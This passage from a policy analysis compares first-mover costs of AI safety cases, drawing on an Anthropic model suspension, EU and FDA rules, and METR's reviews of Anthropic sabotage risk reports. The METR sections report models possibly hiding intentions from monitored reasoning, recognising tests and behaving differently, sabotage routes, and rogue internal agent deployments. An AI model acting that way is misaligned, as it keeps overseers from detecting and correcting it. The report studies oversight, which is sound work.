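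- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level. Raters can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the first score is zero and the rating stops at CJS-0.

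If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, because weaker models could already do the same things. That rating would be more persuasive if a company with no stake in the dispute had written the scale. But a scale like this would let an official who disagreed challenge a particular score, whereas in June the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was.

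The first score also puts the pioneer at a disadvantage. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak of the first model with some new hacking ability will therefore tend to rate higher than the same jailbreak of a later model.

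This makes sense as a measure of danger, because another way to do something anyone can already do adds little risk. But a follower gets the lower rating only once the ability is widely available. If the first developer's safeguards work and nobody else offers the ability, a jailbreak of the follower's model is as serious as a jailbreak of the first developer's.

The scale is only a draft, and officials would still have to decide which level justifies withdrawing a model and who should do the rating.

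### Did Anthropic pay for being first?

Anthropic was the first company to put a model this capable on general sale, and the government treated it the most harshly. Going first seems to be a reason, but the government may also have acted because the model was dangerous, because it was in a dispute with Anthropic, or because it would have restricted any model that capable.

The government did have a security concern, though perhaps not mainly about the jailbreak. In the spring, officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to The Washington Post, which also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.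 A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Controls on foreign nationals are a fairly good response to that worry but a poor one to the jailbreak, since an American criminal could use it too. Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were also poor. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of frightening people to win favourable regulation. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, although the order did not require clearance and its framework did not yet exist. A White House official said the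 Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the suspension.

Politics can't be the whole explanation, because the government also restricted OpenAI, which had better relations with it. Politics may explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice while OpenAI had weeks of discussion. But timing could also explain the difference, since officials became alarmed after Fable 5 went on sale but before GPT-5.6 did.

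The model's capability explains more of what happened to both companies. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, and that other models fell below that level. GPT-5.6 was close to it. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that some early testers thought the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 was comparable to Fable 5, while one found Fable 5 better at almost every task.

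OpenAI also lost about two weeks, so most of Anthropic's lost time may be a delay that any developer would face on reaching this level, rather than a result of going first. OpenAI avoided the sudden withdrawal and the public argument about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. Those are the most likely disadvantages of going first, but Anthropic was both first and on bad terms with the government, and we can't separate the effects of the two from a single case. It would help to see how officials treat a third developer with a model at the same level and equally poor relations with them.

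Anthropic's openness may have added to its burden. It had said publicly that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and officials then wanted to be consulted about models above Mythos's level. A company that said less about its model's dangers might have attracted less attention, at least until someone else discovered them. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer for them to disclose less.

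Anthropic also had the money, contacts and advanced product that make going first easier when requirements are unclear. It had raised $65 billion shortly before the launch and had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. Its contacts did not prevent the suspension, but it had enough money to survive one. A smaller developer that depended on a single model might have run out of cash, or permanently lost its customers, before officials decided what they wanted.

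## How later developers reuse the first case

Going second saves money only if something from the first case also applies to another company's model. A later developer might reuse the structure of the argument, the test methods, the evidence or the reviewer's decision. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI seems to have reused little of Anthropic's evidence.

### What a follower can copy

The structure of the first case is the easiest part to copy, because a competitor only has to read it. In 2024, outside researchers described an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Google DeepMind adopted it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), alongside an argument for models that have dangerous abilities and depend on safeguards.

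A developer that borrows the structure of an earlier safety case would still have to work out its own figures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a growing danger and respond to it, and describes that figure as an arbitrary placeholder. Differences in terminology can also make reuse harder. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim".

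Later developers can reuse a test method if the first developer publishes it, and the draft severity scale for jailbreaks is one attempt at a shared method. But developers have reasons to keep tests secret. A test loses its value if the questions end up in a model's training data, and a good test of knowledge about biological weapons may be dangerous to publish. Companies may also test for the same danger in different ways. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

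Evidence is harder to reuse, since most of it concerns a single model. Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 can't establish that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 work. But some evidence is about people and can be reused. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) compares a model's hacking scores with those of a human cybersecurity apprentice. Once somebody has paid apprentices to do a set of tasks, any developer that uses the same tasks can use the apprentices' scores.

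A reviewer's decision is useful to later developers if it is public, gives reasons and binds the reviewer to some extent. Redactions do the most harm in the decision and the evidence, because a later developer can often guess the outline of an argument but not what persuaded the officials. In Europe, reviewers have had little time to make decisions of any kind. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

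### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows developers to build on an earlier assessment. A developer has fewer duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

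- It went on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
- The developer that wants to rely on it has "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, although the developer can disregard small gains that add no material risk. It must also have no known difference in design or safeguards that could make it materially more dangerous. Where information is missing, the developer must allow a wide safety margin.

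The AI Office only has to have received the report on the reference model, not agreed with it. A developer that uses the rule is therefore relying on an earlier company's judgement of its own model, or on that model having already been on sale in July 2025.

A developer that qualifies doesn't have to get independent outsiders to evaluate the model before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its model report. If the new model is similar to the reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. It must still assess the risks and write a model report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

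### Can a rival use the European rule?

The visibility condition prevents most rivals from reusing the first case. The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models, but it assumes this about another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). Companies that sell access to closed models guard their parameters closely, so OpenAI, for example, does not have this level of access to Claude.

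A rival could argue that it knows enough from other sources, because the Code doesn't say these are the only two ways to have sufficient visibility. But the rival would learn little from the first developer's paperwork, because the public summary gives only a high-level description, without sensitive commercial information, and the AI Office must keep the full report confidential.

If Birch, from the invented example, later releases a smaller and cheaper version of the model it submitted in Brussels, it can use that earlier model as the reference. Alder can't, unless Birch lets it inspect the model.

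Models with public parameters, usually called open-weight models, are a partial exception. Anyone can download and study them, though a rival may still not know enough about how the developer trained them. Many of the leading ones come from Meta and Chinese AI companies, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the notable developers that had not signed the Code by January. Without a report under the Code, a model these companies released after July 2025 can't be a reference model. Their older models can be, but a new model that scores no higher than an open-weight model from mid-2025 is far behind the frontier.

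Another exemption is easier for rivals to use because it requires no inside knowledge. A signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitments for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The signatory benefits from another company's decision to publish its model's parameters, whether or not that company ever wrote a safety case.

The similarity rule therefore mainly helps the company that made the reference model. It is most useful for cheaper versions and minor updates, since the company's next flagship should score higher and normally won't qualify. In the waiting game, the rule lowers the cost of Cedar's second submission but not Elm's cost of copying Cedar's first, so it gives both companies slightly more reason to go first.

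### Substantial equivalence in the United States

American device law is more favorable to rivals. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually get it cleared by showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Stern's study of high-risk devices excluded this route. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must provide evidence that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

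| | EU rule for similar models | US substantial equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose earlier product can a company use? | In practice, mostly its own | Anyone's |
| What must it know about that product? | Enough to assess it from the inside | Its purpose, technology and performance |
| Who accepts the comparison? | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it | The FDA, before the device goes on sale |
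| What does the company avoid? | Outside evaluation, a public summary and some updates | A high-risk application and often a new clinical trial |

A competitor can use an earlier device as a predicate without its maker's consent or knowledge. The competitor can read the FDA's public summary of the device, buy one and test it. The new device can then become the predicate for another, so after a long chain of comparisons, the latest device may differ greatly from any that the FDA examined closely.

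Europe has good reason to ask for more. Two AI models can have the same benchmark scores but behave differently when somebody attacks their safeguards, and an outsider might not find the difference by using them. But this caution makes rivals repeat work, including work that would have produced the same result.

### IDx-DR and the devices that followed

A device with no predicate can't use the equivalence route. If its risk is moderate, the company can ask the FDA to create a new class for it through a procedure called De Novo, and later companies can then use the device as their predicate. Later companies also pay lower official fees. In the 2018 financial year, the standard fee was about 93,000 dollars for a De Novo request and 10,600 for an equivalence application, with discounts for small businesses.

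The Iowa company IDx used the De Novo route for IDx-DR. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, diabetes-related damage that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised.

IDx had to show that a machine could do this safely in an ordinary doctor's office. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes how the company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images. IDx had decided in advance that the software must detect more than 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of the others (its specificity). The software's sensitivity was 87.2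 per cent and its specificity was 90.7 per cent.

The FDA received the request on 12 January 2018 and granted it 89 days later, on 11 April, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*. The FDA had given IDx-DR breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with reviewers during development, so much of the discussion had probably taken place before those 89 days began.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines the new class as software that uses an adaptive algorithm to screen images of the eye for retinal disease. The FDA also set conditions for later products in the class, including software testing based on a thorough analysis of possible hazards and clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use. Later developers therefore knew roughly what evidence they needed, but they had to collect it themselves.

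The table shows what IDx and two rivals submitted.

| Product | FDA decision | Main clinical evidence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | New trial, 900 people | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt | 2020 | Its maker's own trial | 96% | 88% |
| IDx-DR version 2.3 | June 2022 | Data from the 2018 trial | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022 | New study, 531 people | 93.0% | 91.4% |

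EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, was the first rival. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes EyeArt's clearance to its performance in a pivotal trial, and *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives the accuracy figures. The products' scores aren't directly comparable because the companies tested different patients.

IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, could reuse its own evidence. For version 2.3, Innolitics' *K213037* lists a retrospective study with data from the original trial, so the company didn't need a new group of patients. Aeye Health, the maker of AEYE-DS, had no such data, and Innolitics' *K221183* records a separate study. That study followed the same general method as IDx's, including a comparison with an independent reading centre, but used different targets of above 82 per cent for sensitivity and above 87 per cent for specificity.

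Aeye Health's first clearance was based on 369 fewer people than IDx's, but the company went on to test many more. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies with over 1,200 patients in total, though some may have been tested for later versions or uses. Several of the paper's authors work for the company.

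Later submissions didn't get a quicker review either. The review of AEYE-DS took 199 days, based on the dates in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, more than twice as long as the review of the original IDx-DR. Digital Diagnostics' follow-up application in December 2020 took 181 days, according to the 510(k) database. These figures don't show that going second slows a review, because the pandemic put pressure on the FDA in those years and IDx-DR's breakthrough status makes the comparison uneven.

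Any large saving for later developers probably came before they applied. IDx had to work out with the FDA how to design a trial of an autonomous diagnostic, and its rivals could read what they settled on. No public record shows how much this saved them. By going first, IDx gained about two years without an authorised competitor and trial data that it could reuse.

### Templates from third parties

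People other than developers can also work out the structure of an argument. Britain's AI Security Institute has been doing this since 2024, and its researchers built directly on earlier academic work on inability arguments, according to Feakins and colleagues. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute, distinguishes a sketch, which is a best guess at an argument for a particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument for developers to fill in.

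The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, written by staff of the institute and the nonprofit GovAI, takes a developer through four steps:

1. State the claim, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Identify the easiest ways it could do serious harm, such as helping a non-expert to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Choose hacking exercises that stand in for those attacks, and explain why they are good substitutes.
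4. Test the model in several settings, with and without human help, and show that it doesn't reach the apprentice's level.

The template starts with the easiest attacks because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. It also has places for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to others, and call the template a proof of concept that doesn't guarantee safety. Feakins and colleagues found that a template of this kind lacked reasoning about novel attacks, so every developer that copies such a template will have the same gap in its safety case.

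A template like this helps later developers more than the first ones. The model behind Fable 5 is far too good at hacking to pass a comparison with an apprentice, but companies well behind the frontier can still use the inability argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for the company-wide framework that the EU's Code requires. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, is in the public domain and comes in English, French and Chinese. It offers ready-made definitions of unacceptable risk, with examples of harm and possible safeguards. METR leaves some parts blank and warns that one of the definitions is vague. It also says that the template isn't its ideal framework and that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance.

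METR based the template mainly on the third draft of the Code, and parts of the template are now out of date. It lets a developer skip some steps for "safely derived models", a term from that draft. The final Code replaced this with the rule on similarly safe or safer models, which has its own conditions. A company that copied METR's wording without checking would cite a rule that isn't in the final Code.

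Developers pay nothing for these templates. British taxpayers fund the institute's share of the work, and donors support GovAI and METR. Lee and colleagues' templates come from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so Australian taxpayers have contributed too. The templates benefit AI companies anywhere, most of which are outside Britain and Australia.

Free templates could shorten a stand-off. In the Cedar and Elm example, if a template cut the cost of the first case from 30 million dollars to 20 million, and copying a finished case still cost 10 million, the advantage of going second would fall from 15 million to 5 million. The average wait would fall from five months to 1.7. The effect would be smaller if the template also made copying cheaper, or if testing made up most of the cost.

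### Customers who can't build on the developer's case

Some of the companies that could reuse a safety case are customers. A manufacturer that puts an AI model into its own product may need a safety case for the whole product, and the developer could save it work by supplying one for the model, which engineers call a component safety case.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, concluded that customers would benefit from component cases but that frontier developers don't currently offer them. They drew this conclusion from the example of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They did not survey developers or customers. For the missing component case, they used one that Google DeepMind had published about scheming,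 in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it.

That substitute shows that a customer can get some help from a published case. But RobotCorp has problems that the developer doesn't. Barrett and colleagues list code already in shipped products among the challenges to its safety case. A developer can switch off a misbehaving agent, but that has no effect on code already running in a robot on a factory floor.

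Developers may have practical reasons not to offer component cases. A customer could treat the case as a promise and sue if it proved wrong. The case might also go out of date quickly, since Lee and colleagues note that a supplier can update a model without the customer's control. IDx-DR's maker deals with part of this problem differently, by accepting contractual liability for the software's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional.

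If developers don't supply component cases, each customer has to investigate the same model separately, usually with less information than the developer has. Together, these investigations could cost much more than one good case, but the expense falls on customers, who have no say in how the developer tests its model.

### Five oil companies and one spill plan

Copying went badly among oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well then leaked for 87 days. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved BP's spill response plan. The plan resembled a safety case in that it was meant to show that the company could cope with a large spill.

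That June, a congressional subcommittee compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Its chairman, Edward Markey, said that the five plans were 90 per cent identical. The same contractor had prepared them all. BP's plan and three of the others mentioned protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. BP's plan and two of the others listed a phone number for the same wildlife expert, who had died in 2005.

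Some of the overlap was reasonable. The companies drilled in the same waters and relied on many of the same spill-response organizations, so they had no reason to describe the same boats differently. Their mistake was to copy statements of fact without checking whether they applied to the Gulf or were still true.

BP's claims about equipment mattered more than its embarrassing mention of walruses. BP wrote in its plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. About 4.9 million barrels escaped, and the government estimated that skimming vessels collected about 3 per cent of that. This was roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole response, less than a third of what BP had said its contractors could recover in one day.

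The daily figure came from a standard formula that used the skimming equipment's rated capacity and took little account of how thinly the oil would spread. Other companies used the same method, so comparing their plans would not have exposed the error. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the capacity suggested in the other four plans was also impressive but unrealistic.

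The regulator had approved all five plans. Each approval may have made the next plan look more normal, though it's equally possible that the regulator didn't read any of them closely. The companies saved money by sharing a contractor's text, and when that text turned out to be wrong, people who lived and worked along the Gulf coast bore much of the loss.

An AI reviewer could face the same problem if several developers fill in one template. Requiring each later developer to mark what it copied and explain why each borrowed fact holds for its own model would help. The EU's similarity rule already requires a written justification of this kind, but only from developers that ask for the lighter treatment. A developer that borrows a rival's argument and submits it as a full assessment doesn't have to say where the argument came from.

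## What reviewers learn from the first submissions

Reviewer learning is the improvement in a reviewer's judgement that comes from working on earlier cases. A reviewer that thinks of a useful question during one review can ask it of every later applicant. The regulator that approved five nearly identical oil spill plans had five chances to ask whether the skimming equipment would work at sea.

A reviewer can learn about the technology, what evidence to request, and the company that submitted the case. If the reviewer discovers a new way for a model to hide its intentions, it can look for the same thing in any developer's model. If it works out which test results matter, it can ask the next developer for them at the start of the review. What it learns about how careful a company is mostly affects that company's later submissions, which may get an easier or harder review.

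Later applicants benefit only if the reviewer keeps good records and retains enough of its staff, because reviewers never write down everything they know. The reviewer also has to publish what it decided and why, or developers can't prepare. The heart devices Stern studied got through the FDA faster after the agency published guidance, though other changes may explain part of that. Government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, but their assessment is known mainly from Anthropic's summary.

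METR, the nonprofit that wrote the framework template described above, has produced the fullest public record of frontier AI review. It has reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports and published its objections. METR had no regulatory power to block a release, and the models in the first three reviews were on sale before it finished. The reviews are therefore better evidence of what a reviewer learns than of the consequences of a refusal.

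### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. Once its models pass a certain level of ability, its safety policy will require a full argument about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said that the company had never prepared such an argument and knew of no example from another developer. They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because it described the existing risk without arguing that it met a level set in advance.

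In its report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave three general reasons. The model was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The report then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model.

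METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions that its judgement would depend on. The list was similar to one METR had used with OpenAI for GPT-5, so METR began with questions it had already developed for another company's model.

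One question on the list led to a correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, the company rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

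METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have misaligned habits so automatic that they never appeared in its written reasoning. The model might also recognize a test without saying so, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. METR thought this unlikely to matter much in such a limited model. It also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them, but had managed to interview only one.

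Anthropic addressed many of the objections during the review. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers. It also supported changes to training that would make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what the model is doing.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the same overall claim about a much stronger model. Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on the model's weakness. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model very probably couldn't hide such goals from those tests, and that monitoring and the model's remaining limits would make ambitious sabotage very difficult.

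Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the conclusion but was uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognized tests and behaved differently as a result, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

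After the pilot, METR had recommended checking whether models could tell a test from real use, and developing tests hard enough to establish an upper limit on what they could do. Three and a half months later, it was still asking for both. Anthropic may not have had time, or nobody may have known how to do it well. Either way, a reviewer can learn what evidence it needs well before any developer can supply it.

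METR also noticed an omission that a reviewer who hadn't read the pilot could easily have overlooked. The pilot had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out of the new report. METR asked Anthropic to restore it but found it still missing from the revised version of 3 March.

Anthropic's other revisions persuaded METR to drop some objections, but not the two major ones. One dropped objection was that Anthropic had focused mainly on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when earlier stages of training might produce them too.

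Anthropic also told METR privately that one of the sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

METR also said it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release doesn't have this evidence, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the same report would have justified a launch.

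Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, while METR had no veto of its own. Anthropic didn't use that power, and METR reworded only one minor objection to protect confidential information.

### A survey of 16 people

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

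METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the section's conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR had also received the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations with employees, and some results from internal monitoring, and it could also draw on what it had learned from its previous review.

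The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent or 45 per cent would have ticked the same box, although 45 per cent is far from "very low". The heading above the question mentioned abilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low answers.

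Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose what to research.

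METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

METR wrote two versions of this review. The first assessed the report as METR received it, and the second allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first version to readers, and it is also more useful to other developers because it shows them which mistakes to avoid.

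### Did later reviews get easier?

The table compares the three reviews. METR calls an objection "significant" if it creates real doubt about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | February risk report, research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| METR completed its text | 28 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
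| Time taken | 69 days | 21 days | 52 days |
| Change in significant objections | From six to three | Two dropped | One dropped |
| Did METR need evidence from public use? | It did not say so | Yes, to be as confident as it was | Yes, together with its own tests |

Three reviews of different documents can't establish that experience made METR faster. The second review took less than a third as long as the pilot, and METR presumably saved time by reusing its grading scheme and its criteria for judging redactions. But Bowman and colleagues had chosen to put completeness ahead of speed in the pilot, and the third review took 52 days even though it covered only one section.

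The last row suggests one reason experience might not make reviews cheaper. Opus 4 was too weak for some gaps in the argument to matter, but with Opus 4.6, METR had to look elsewhere for reassurance because of the same kind of gap. Some of what a reviewer learns about one model stops being useful when the next one is more capable, whereas an FDA reviewer could keep using most of what the agency had learned from earlier defibrillators.

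Other developers can still save some work. METR published its objections, its recommendations and its ten assumptions, though not Anthropic's answers. A competitor that reads this material can design a better staff survey with almost no extra effort. It would have more trouble with models that recognize tests, because METR identified that problem but didn't supply a solution.

### Four companies and no template

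Between the reviews of single reports, METR also tried assessing several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR thanked the companies' staff for helping to develop a process with "no established template". It decided to assess each company instead of one model, so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a model release. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what private information METR could publish. In the public report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without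 human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

No company could veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could have left the pilot without anyone outside knowing, and each could redact or anonymize its own information. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these terms. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

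METR could learn from the differences between four developers, but the public mostly saw what they had in common. A fifth developer could learn how the assessment works, but not which company's monitoring had impressed METR most. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would show how much of the process it can reuse.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR got much deeper access to Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

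METR spent the time studying how much AI was speeding up research before it could replace researchers, the question it had raised in the spring. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had already raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk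 Report* (2026).

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic told the public in its August report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

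METR was free to publish its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

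The redactions to the two sabotage reports had been small, and METR had thought them reasonable. The November evidence was more sensitive because it concerned ways to speed up AI research that competitors would like to copy. Faster research elsewhere might also increase the danger METR was assessing, so Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy.

A competitor can copy the outline of METR's method, which compares how fast benchmark scores grew before and after October 2025, but it can't see most of the internal evidence that METR found most persuasive. If METR reviews that competitor next, its staff can use their experience to ask better questions, provided they don't reveal Anthropic's secrets. What METR learned then reaches only the developers it reviews, and they may never find out the reasons for its questions.

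### California's way of gathering evidence

California is trying to learn from many developers at once. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Legislators in California or elsewhere can use what companies disclose, including reports of serious incidents, to write better rules. For example, they could learn from several years of incident reports that one kind of safeguard often fails, which they might miss if they reviewed a single company.

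How much reviewers learn from the first submissions depends on the quality of what companies disclose. Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold looked like a clear result until METR asked about the individual answers. An official with only the public statement would have recorded a mistake as evidence. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The state's early decisions about how detailed a company's framework must be will also affect how much anyone can learn from it.

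California will also need people who can interpret the evidence. One of the Carnegie report's writers later joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers joined OpenAI.

### Does the reviewer adopt the first company's view?

A reviewer that learns mainly from one company may come to see the risks as that company does. METR's reviews of the two sabotage reports followed Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe, and METR accepted that a low risk on every listed route meant a low risk overall. If Anthropic had left out an important route, METR would have had to think of it on its own. A later developer with a different kind of model might also face questions that suit Claude better than its own system.

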